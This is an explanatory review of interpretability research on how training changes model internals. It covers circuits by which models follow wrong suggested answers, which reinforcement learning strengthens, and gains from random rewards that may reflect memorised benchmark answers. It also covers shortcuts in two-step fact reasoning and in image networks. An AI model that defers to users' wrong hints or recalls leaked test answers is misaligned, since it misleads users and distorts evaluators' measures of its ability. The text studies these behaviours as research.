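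An experiment without any training gives the best evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability. Gupta and colleagues put eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question, and the model's hint-following rose from 22% to 69%. The weights were unchanged, so the dialogue must have activated something that pretraining had produced. The chat format also mattered. On 41 items that the model could answer after either version of the text, it followed the hint 46% of the time when the text was formatted as a chat and never when the same text had no chat roles.

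### Swapping attention between checkpoints

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have published checkpoints from successive stages of training. The last stage, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the known one, determines the reward. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a hint raised the probability of the hinted option before and after RLVR. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, at 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, whose weights barely changed during RLVR.

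To locate the cause, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention between the checkpoints. They gave both checkpoints the same prompt and recorded their attention weights. They then ran one checkpoint again with the other's attention weights in six middle layers, just below the first layer containing a head that reads the hinted letter. Attention knockout cuts connections, whereas this swap only changes their strength to a value that a closely related model really uses. If $S$ is the effect of the hint, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

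$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose a hint raises the probability of the wrong option by 40 points in the DPO checkpoint and by 46 in the final one. If the increase in the DPO checkpoint becomes 44 points when it is given the final checkpoint's attention, that closes 4 points of the 6-point gap, so $M=4/6$, or 67%. For suggested answers, the measured values of $M$ were 72% and 73% in Tülu 3 8B and 61% and 62% in OLMo 2 7B. Each model has two values because either checkpoint can be given the other's attention.

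The first controls failed in Tülu. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the six middle layers transfer more than twice as much as any comparison set that excluded the middle and hint-reading layers. But two random sets transferred 63–74%, as much as the middle layers. Both included layer 17, which contains the most important head for passing the hint on to the answer. A second round of controls also excluded layer 17, and all 20 random sets in each model transferred less than 30% in either direction.

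The second result supports the claim that the change lies in the region of the hint-following circuit. But Gupta and colleagues noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, and they ran the new controls on the same questions, fewer than 60 per model. Swapping layer 17 alone transferred 64–68% of the difference in Tülu, so the six middle layers are one of several places where an intervention works.

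For two other kinds of hint, three of the four cases had a measurable difference to transfer, and in those three the swap also transferred 48–78% of it. One random set in Tülu reached 47%, which again broke a rule fixed in advance.

### When following a hint is useful

The model uses the same route to follow correct suggestions, so a developer who simply weakened it would lose much of their benefit too. In Gemma 2 2B, Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the words "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the increase in hint-following caused by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy gain from correct ones.

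Reasoning in writing before answering helped less evenly across tasks. It cut the rate at which Tülu 3 8B followed wrong hints from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, most facts can't be derived from the question.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. When the models answered trivia questions in their own words, patching the heads reversed only 16% of the switches in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B, where patching one random set of heads reversed almost as many.

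### Rewards unrelated to the answer

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

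A reward decided by coin toss doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so over many problems it should reinforce each kind of answer as often as it discourages it. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move a probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a word with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping only cuts off decreases. For a word with a probability of 0.1, clipping can cut off both increases and decreases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to do.

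For Qwen2.5-Math, one such preference was to reason by writing code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to more than 90% with rewards of this kind, and accuracy rose along with it.

### The claim that training triggers memorised answers

Another explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025, as reported in the review *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that such leaks make the gains from random rewards unreliable.

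In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism inside the same Qwen model. They claim that training with random or wrong rewards activates a shortcut that recalls stored answers and bypasses reasoning. This would be a bypass in the full sense if the model could also have solved the problems by reasoning.

Their first evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, it is

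$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives each 0.5, the perplexity is 2. During training with wrong rewards, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. On LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues treat as free of leaks, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. In Llama and OLMo, answer and full-text perplexity both rose.

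Recall would produce this pattern, but LiveMathBench is also much harder for the model, which after training correctly answered only 21% of a sample of LiveMathBench problems. A model that had only become better at presenting solutions it could already find might also grow more confident in its answers on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench.

### Patching layers 18 to 20

Yan and colleagues next copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying MLP outputs recovered more of the gain than copying attention activations. Recovery was high from the early layers to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt the network to the recalled answer.

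Patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because patching earlier layers worked about as well. Yan and colleagues give other evidence for these layers, including that a probe best separated suspected leaked problems from others at layer 20. But the conflict between option names and descriptions in Laya showed that a probe can find information far from where the model uses it.

The control models are also less informative than they seem. Llama and OLMo showed no comparable recovery, which Yan and colleagues attribute to their having no memorised answers to activate. But these models had hardly improved in training, so there was little gain to recover whether or not they had memorised answers. Qwen3-8B would have been a better control because it improved greatly and showed signs of having memorised the benchmark. Its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo, and Yan and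 colleagues attribute this to weaker memorisation.

### How much those layers explain

If layers 18 to 20 hold the shortcut, giving them back their original weights should remove most of the gain. Yan and colleagues tried this on questions that they classed as leaked because the model had got them wrong before training and right afterwards:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
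| Fully trained | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 restored to their original weights | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 restored to their original weights | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 21–22 keep their trained weights | 80% | 32% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

The original model scored 78% on MATH-500, which is the right baseline for the other scores. Training raised the score to 98%, and restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered it to 86%, removing 12 of the 20 points gained. With only layers 21 and 22 trained, the model scored 80%, just 2 points above the original. These figures suggest that layers 18 to 20 matter more than layers 21 and 22, but that they account for only part of the gain.

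The MinervaMath results are harder to reconcile with a shortcut confined to these layers. Restoring the original weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 16 of the 38 points gained. Keeping the trained weights in layers 18 to 22 and restoring the rest of the network gave 46% accuracy, below the original model's 50%. The gain must therefore depend heavily on changes in other layers.

The baseline also casts doubt on the whole analysis. By definition, the original model got these questions wrong, so its score should be close to 0%, but it scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions. Differences in the prompt or in random sampling might explain this. The original model could evidently answer most of these questions under some conditions, so a wrong answer before training and a right one afterwards is weak evidence that the answer was inaccessible until training.

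When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights of layers 18 to 20 with random ones, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 34%. They take this as a sign that the layers are essential for retrieval, but randomising three layers in the middle of a network could damage almost any ability. Restoring the same layers in a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6% (from 15 correct answers out of 38 to one).

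A more selective test gave similar results to those in the table. Yan and colleagues used a probe to flag suspicious prompts and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only on those prompts. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and the intervention made the model fail on 19. The probe flagged none of the questions from LiveMathBench. Some of the gain seems to depend on components that matter mainly for familiar problems, but most of the answers stayed correct.

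A conflict test would address the claim more directly. It would change a number in a memorised problem so that the right answer also changed. A model that relied on recall should often still give the old answer.

### Answer format and existing ability

Random rewards may instead teach a model to present its answers properly, or to use an ability it already has. Yan and colleagues themselves suggest this for LiveMathBench, where accuracy rose slightly and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed improvements in reasoning should at least exceed those from adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

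A prompt can also help a model recall an answer, so these results don't rule out memorisation. Newly generated problems are a better test because their answers can't have been in the pretraining data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on such problems in arithmetic. At a checkpoint early in the final phase of pretraining, which uses more specialised data, training with random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points from a baseline of 13.5%.

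Four of the eight runs behind that average reached 59–77.5%, and the others did far worse. The effect also varied across the twelve checkpoints from this phase. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Random rewards can therefore unlock an ability without leaked answers, but not reliably.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version gave the model a problem to solve or an answer to recall, so the instruction must have prompted a general way of responding that random rewards could strengthen. Mao and colleagues accept that this may be something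 shallow, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

They also found that a model's current accuracy can't fully explain its gains from random rewards, contrary to what *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) had proposed. They trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same set of answers with the same random rewards. On one such set, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from what each checkpoint could learn from the same training signal.

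Recall and better use of existing skills could both contribute to the gains on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence from Qwen makes recall plausible for some problems, but it does not show that the trained model stopped reasoning about problems it could have solved.

### Why these methods may favour existing routes

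In all these cases, training mainly changed how much a model used something it already had. DPO reduced use of the route to toxic words, while assistant training and reinforcement learning increased use of the route from hints to answers. Random rewards also strengthened something that was present in Qwen beforehand, whether that was recall, code or a way of presenting answers.

The training methods give some reason to expect this. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already sometimes produces, and DPO measures every change against the original model. By contrast, an actor's name in a film review gained its influence from labels that supplied the association directly.

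More informative rewards could still build new routes over time. At the end of the main phase of pretraining, OLMo 2 7B solved 2.5% of Mao and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Random rewards raised this by an average of 4.3 percentage points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 79.5. Nobody has traced whether the larger gain came from a new computation or from an existing one that random rewards could not reach. The other studies would probably have missed a new route, because they mostly looked for known components before and after training. Gupta and colleagues therefore claim only that later training did not build the circuit they had identified.

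## Two-step questions: when models skip the middle step

It is hard to tell whether Qwen recalled its answers to mathematics problems or worked them out, partly because a long solution can go through many intermediate results. Questions that combine two facts are easier to study. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can work out that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each step a *hop* and call Texas, which connects the two facts, the *bridge entity*. Because the intermediate result has a name, they can look for it inside the network and patch in another US state, as in the earlier Chicago example.

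Studies of two-step questions usually make the model answer immediately. If it could first write "Dallas is in Texas", it could read the bridge, Texas, from its own text and would have only a one-step question left. Without that text, it has to do both steps in a single pass through its layers, finishing the first early enough to leave layers for the second.

A model may recall both facts when asked separately but be unable to use the first to look up the second, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it skipped the middle step. A model that answers correctly may still have skipped it, because Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts and the model may simply associate them.

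### Ruling out direct associations

A fair test must leave out questions that a model can answer from such associations. This is hard with real facts because researchers can't reliably search all of a large model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier work that attributes most, but not all, of models' success on two-step questions to memorised answers.

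One solution is to combine facts that hardly ever occur together. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge is the number 86, and few texts connect Tesla with element 86. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Three of the models scored as follows:

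| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers 1 to 300. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, and adding them raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the test counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

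A newer model does much better. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 prompts, asking each at least 20 times. One group of prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor gave his name to a capital city's airport. Each version below adds a step to the one before:

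| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The test was small and informal, but Subramani made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

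These released models were pretrained and then fine-tuned as chatbots. Their scores show that the strongest current models can often combine facts without writing anything down, but not which stage of training produced that ability. Weaker models may lack the ability, in which case fine-tuning has nothing to bypass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained from scratch on ordinary text and tested on questions about a birth year that they could work out only by first identifying an intermediate person. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text.

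Models often fail to combine facts even when they can recall each one. *Omanic* (2026) reports accuracy of only about 60% when models had to answer multi-step questions directly, even on questions where they had got every step right.

### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues invented facts so that the models could not already have memorised the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

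The data contained 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models trained on both facts and on the two-step question, with and without written reasoning, so that they could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, they trained only on the separate facts. On these, all four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the middle step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

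In Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability the models assigned to the right answer. It was hardly higher than the probability of an answer taken at random from another test question. Even a weak two-step computation should have made the right answer somewhat more probable, so it is unlikely that the models were combining the facts and something else outweighed the result.

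Balesni and colleagues then tried two remedies. If a network stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, it retrieves the bridge too late to use it, so they trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. Order alone couldn't have explained a complete failure, because random placement would put the facts in the right order about half of the time. They also added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge in layer 10. Llama learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

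The models did better when both facts about a person appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as two-step reasoning, but they point out that such documents make Russ directly predictive of Showing. The improvement could therefore come from a shortcut that fine-tuning created. Llama could also combine invented facts without any fine-tuning when it read them in the prompt and didn't have to retrieve either one from its weights.

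The best evidence that models actually reason in two steps comes from questions that combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. No text connects her with Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the models recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. They answered about 20% of the two-step questions, or roughly three in ten of those for which they probably knew both facts.

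Balesni and colleagues found this result surprising. If facts learned in fine-tuning were unsuitable for two-step reasoning, a single invented fact should have prevented it.

### Why the second fact matters more

A later study suggests an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. The network saw every fact by itself, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. Call these facts familiar and the other 5% unfamiliar. New two-step questions then fall into four groups:

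| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | about 100% |
| Unfamiliar | Familiar | over 80% |
| Familiar | Unfamiliar | about 0% |
| Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | about 0% |

The network could thus use an unfamiliar fact for the first step but not for the second. The results for Llama fit this pattern. When both facts were invented, the model had never used the second fact as a second step. When only the first was invented, the second came from pretraining, where the model probably had many chances to use it that way. Balesni and colleagues didn't test the combination of a real first fact and an invented second one, for which this explanation predicts failure.

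To find out why the second fact matters, Zhang and colleagues first located the bridge. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from a middle layer into output scores as if it came from the last layer. By layer 5, the vector at the position of the first relation ("is in the state", in the Dallas example) strongly indicated the bridge. The final answer began to appear one layer later, at the position of the second relation.

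They then used patching to test whether the network represents a bridge the same way whichever fact leads to it. In the Dallas example, they would replace the vector for Texas with one produced by a fact about Houston. If the network represents Texas the same way in both cases, it should still answer "Austin". Early in training, the answer rarely survived the swap. Swaps between familiar facts began to work just as the network learned to answer new questions made of two familiar facts. Later, vectors from unfamiliar facts also worked, and accuracy on questions with an unfamiliar first fact rose at about the same time. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, so the answer depended on the bridge.

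The first step therefore works, and the problem must lie in the second. When the network learns the single fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, the word "Texas" is in the input, so the lower layers can look up "Austin" directly, and the upper layers only have to convert the result into an output. In the two-step question, the network doesn't have Texas until layer 5, so the upper layers have to do the lookup. They are trained to do this only for facts that appear as the second step of a training question.

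Zhang and colleagues support this explanation in two ways. First, for single facts, a linear function could predict the network's final vector almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, so the upper layers did little more than convert one into the other. The prediction was worse for two-step questions. Second, they stopped the last position from attending to the earlier entity, three layers at a time. Blocking layers 6 to 8 hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced it almost to zero on two-step questions. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect.

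More direct evidence comes from training only the upper layers on the unfamiliar facts, with the network's own internal vectors as input instead of words. Accuracy on both failing groups rose substantially, although this training added no new two-step questions.

This experiment doesn't show a shortcut displacing a better computation. The network computes the bridge and stores the second fact, but it stores that fact too early in the network for the bridge to reach it. Earlier in training, the network went through a stage that looks more like a shortcut. After 3,000 training steps, the answers to training questions were already emerging before any clear sign of the bridge, so the network had apparently memorised them. It learned the two-step method only later.

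The experiment involved no pretraining or fine-tuning, and a small network trained only on random facts may not learn the way a language model does. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a model fine-tuned on isolated facts will be able to recite them but not use them as the second step in its reasoning.

### Running the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues also tried a *looped* network, which runs its lower four layers twice in place of separate upper layers, so any fact it can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. This raised accuracy from almost zero to 97% on questions with a familiar first fact and an unfamiliar second one. When both facts were unfamiliar, they report 84% accuracy in their main results but 60% elsewhere. On ordinary-language questions based on Wikidata facts, a similar looped network scored 79% when only the second fact was unfamiliar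 and 66% when both were.

GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects this partly explains its scores, since a second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. OpenAI attributes the scores simply to greater intelligence. The two explanations are hard to separate without a comparable model that has no loop.

### A remedy that creates a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues changed the network, whereas *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) changed the training data. Lin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on single facts only, so every two-step question was new, and the networks failed to answer them. To find out why, they patched the vector a network had computed for the bridge into the position where the bridge's name would normally appear. The network still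 couldn't continue to the answer, because nothing in training had taught it that "Texas" as an output and "Texas" as an input are the same thing.

The remedy, called the *identity bridge*, is to add training examples in which the input and the right output are both "Texas". With these examples, networks of several designs answered nearly all of the simplest two-step questions correctly.

The reason is easiest to see in a one-layer model that Lin and colleagues analysed mathematically. In this model, each input word gives a score to every possible output, and the model adds up the scores. The numbers below come from their proof, applied to the Dallas example and without a small constant that affects all outputs equally:

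| Input | Texas | Austin | Any other state | Any other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "is in the state" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "has the capital" | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

These scores fit all three kinds of training example:

- "Dallas is in the state" gives Texas $1+0.5=1.5$, and no other output gets more than 0.5.
- "Texas has the capital" gives Austin $1+1=2$, and no other output gets more than 1.
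- "Texas" alone gives Texas 2 and Austin 1.

For the two-step question, the model adds the scores of Dallas and both relations:

$$\text{Austin: } 0.5-0.5+1=1, \qquad \text{Texas: } 1+0.5-1=0.5$$

Other capitals also get 0.5 and other states get −0.5, so the model correctly answers "Austin". This sum does not include the row for Texas. The answer is correct because Dallas itself gives Austin a score of 0.5, although no training example connected the two.

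This link arises because gradient descent favours solutions in which different inputs share structure, as with the shared pathway described earlier. The identity examples require Texas to score highly for both Texas and Austin. The most efficient way to connect Dallas with Texas is then to reuse the same pattern at half the strength, which also links Dallas to Austin. Without the identity examples, Texas needs to score highly only for Austin, so there is no such pattern to share. One optimal solution then gives Dallas a score of 1 for Texas and about 0 for every other output, while the relations contribute nothing, so the model answers the two-step question with "Texas". Lin and colleagues proved, under a technical assumption about the solution, that the one-layer model succeeds with identity examples if there are enough entities, and fails without identity examples.

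The remedy therefore improves accuracy on new questions by creating a shortcut. Because this model has only one layer and couldn't take two steps in sequence, the shortcut doesn't bypass a middle step. A direct link from Dallas can't indicate which answer is right if Dallas leads to many different answers depending on the first relation. As expected, accuracy fell in both the one-layer model and standard transformers as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine.

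Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large weights more heavily, prevented much of this fall. Either change also brought the network's internal vector for "Dallas is in the state" closer to its vector for "Texas", which suggests that the network had begun to use the bridge.

### Direct links in fine-tuned language models

Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained language models. These models probably don't need identity examples, since pretraining on ordinary text gives them plenty of practice at repeating words. Checkpoints of OLMo 2 could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities when asked.

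Researchers fine-tuned several models on single facts and tested them on two-step questions, such as where the writer of a certain novel was born. They then gave the models prompts that left out the middle relation, such as "[the novel] was born in the city of". If a model has a direct link from the novel to the city, this prompt should still make the right city more probable. The probability of the right city had risen strongly for two-step questions that the models answered correctly after fine-tuning, but only slightly for those they still got wrong.

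Of the two-step studies here, this one comes closest to showing that fine-tuning itself strengthens a shorter route, but its evidence is a correlation and has another possible explanation. A language model may interpret a phrase about a novel being born as referring to the novel's author, then take both steps as usual. Better knowledge of the single facts would then make the right city more probable without any direct link. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the model's representation of the author while it processes such a prompt, which would leave the answer unchanged if the model used a direct link.

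### Two routes in one model

A model may also use both routes at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to the summary in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model internally identified Texas, then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to predict Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues describe these results as showing true two-step circuits that coexist with shortcut circuits.

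Changing the state changed the answer, so this is not a bypass. The two routes give the same answer for Dallas, but they could give different answers for a city that people often mention together with the wrong capital.

Haiku had been through both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the experiment didn't compare it with an earlier checkpoint. The direct route may well come from pretraining, since many texts mention both cities.

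The order in which information appears inside a network doesn't establish which route the network uses. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests whether language models take the two steps in successive groups of layers. According to Lin and colleagues, it found that the final answer can become readable from a model's activations before the bridge (the result of the first step) does. A direct route would produce this order, but the bridge might also be present early in a form that the reading method misses.

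### When the tool skips the step

Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* to find the routes in Haiku. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The researchers then traced how the active features influence one another and the answer.

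Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that cross-layer transcoders can make a model appear to skip steps it takes. They built a small network that computes logical functions in a known sequence of steps, then trained a cross-layer transcoder on it. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with several one-step connections added together.

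The penalty that keeps most of a transcoder's features inactive can make tracing miss the middle step. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A faithful description needs an active feature for Dallas in an early layer and another for Texas in a middle layer. But the Dallas feature can write to all later layers, so it can supply the signal for Texas in the middle layers and for Austin in the late ones. The transcoder then matches the model's activations on this question with one active feature instead of two. Because the penalty grows with each active feature, training favours the description without the Texas feature, and tracing shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin that the model doesn't have.

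The evidence that Haiku uses a middle feature for Texas is therefore stronger than the evidence that it connects Dallas directly to Austin. The penalty works against middle features, so it can't easily explain why the tracing found one for Texas, and the swap with California confirmed that the feature matters. The direct connection is what the penalty would produce by mistake, but it may still be real, since a model is likely to learn such a common association.

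A *per-layer transcoder*, whose features write only to the layer they read from, can't skip layers in this way. Lange and colleagues report preliminary evidence from real language models that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. However, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have reimplemented Anthropic's method for open models and reproduced many of its findings. One widely used version began with per-layer transcoders, so the method's results don't all depend on the design that Lange and colleagues criticise.

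Researchers can also test a suspected direct route without any transcoder, by ablating the information about Texas in the model's own activations.

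## Layer-by-layer experiments and repairs

Tracing a shortcut one feature at a time is slow, and the tools can miss steps in the network's computation. A coarser approach combines blocks of layers from a network trained with a shortcut cue and one trained without it, then measures which blocks cause the errors. Attempts to repair a network by retraining only part of it give similar evidence, because retraining one layer can work only if the rest of the network already supplies what that layer needs.

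### Training with and without the cue

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four kinds of image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one task, the networks sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Each photograph had a handwritten digit blended into its top left corner. In the clean data the digit was random, while in the skewed data it matched the class in about 127 of every 128 images. In the other two tasks, the shortcuts were the background behind a bird and the gender of a person whose hair colour the network had to classify.

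Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained two networks in parallel. One learned from clean images. The other, a hybrid, learned from the same images with the cue added, but after each training step the researchers overwrote some of its blocks with the corresponding blocks from the clean network. The hybrid's remaining blocks thus learned from images with the cue while adapting gradually to the clean blocks, much as they would in ordinary training. The researchers also built the opposite hybrid, which shared blocks with a network trained on images with the cue and trained the rest on clean images.

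### Encoding and forgetting

Suppose $E$ is the error rate on clean test images. Its first subscript shows whether the early blocks learned from clean ($c$) or skewed ($s$) data, and its second shows the same for the later blocks. The damage done by the cue is then $E_{ss}-E_{cc}$, which splits in two ways:

$$E_{ss}-E_{cc}=\underbrace{(E_{ss}-E_{cs})}_{\text{encoding}}+(E_{cs}-E_{cc})$$

$$E_{ss}-E_{cc}=(E_{ss}-E_{sc})+\underbrace{(E_{sc}-E_{cc})}_{\text{forgetting}}$$

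*Encoding* is the damage that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data while the later blocks learn from skewed data. It measures how far the early blocks make the cue available. *Forgetting* is the damage that remains when the early blocks have learned from skewed data but the later blocks learn from clean data. It measures how far the early blocks have lost the features the task requires.

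To find each block's share, Tsoy and Konstantinov enlarged the group of early blocks one block at a time and recorded how much each measure grew. For DeiT-Ti, a small image transformer, the watermark raised the error rate from 3.4% to 17.5%, and the shares were as follows:

| Block | Share of encoding | Share of forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (input layer) | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 40.3% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 39.5% | 1.9% |
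| 4 | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| 6 (output layer) | 0.1% | 80.6% |

The first three blocks account for 80.9% of the encoding. If they come from the clean network, the error rate is only about 6.1%, even though the other three blocks were trained on skewed data.

Training only the output layer on clean data, with the other five blocks left as the skewed training made them, removes 80.6% of the damage (last row) and lowers the error rate to about 6.1%. Those five blocks must therefore have kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects, even though "forgetting" suggests a loss. The skewed output layer gave that information too little weight. The remaining 19.4% of the damage, or 2.7 percentage points, reflects features that the earlier blocks had lost or made harder to use.

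The reverse experiment shows that the output layer can't create the shortcut alone. With an output layer trained on skewed data on top of five clean blocks, the network misclassified 3.4% of test images even though their watermarks always matched the class. The fully skewed network misclassified only 0.3% of the same images. The clean blocks evidently passed on almost no information about the watermark that the output layer could use.

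Tsoy and Konstantinov compared two fine-tuned networks with each other, but neither with the pretrained one, so their comparison doesn't establish that skewed fine-tuning created the digit detector. The clean images also contained digits, but these were random, so clean training encouraged the network to ignore them. The pretrained network may already have been able to recognise digits, in which case skewed training kept an ability that clean training suppressed.

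### Whether the shortcut is one short wire

No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the networks. Taking only one block of DeiT-Ti from the clean network reduced the damage by 33.5% for block 2, 42.9% for block 3, 48.8% for block 4 and 25.4% for block 5. These reductions add up to more than 100%, which would be expected if recognising a digit depends on several blocks in sequence, so that interfering with any of them weakens the cue.

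Forgetting showed the opposite pattern. A single skewed block did almost no harm when the others learned from clean data, and the blocks' individual contributions added up to only about 3%. Even the output layer, which has an 80.6% share in the table, contributed nothing measurable alone, because the clean blocks below could adapt to it. Its large share arises only when the blocks below have also learned from skewed data.

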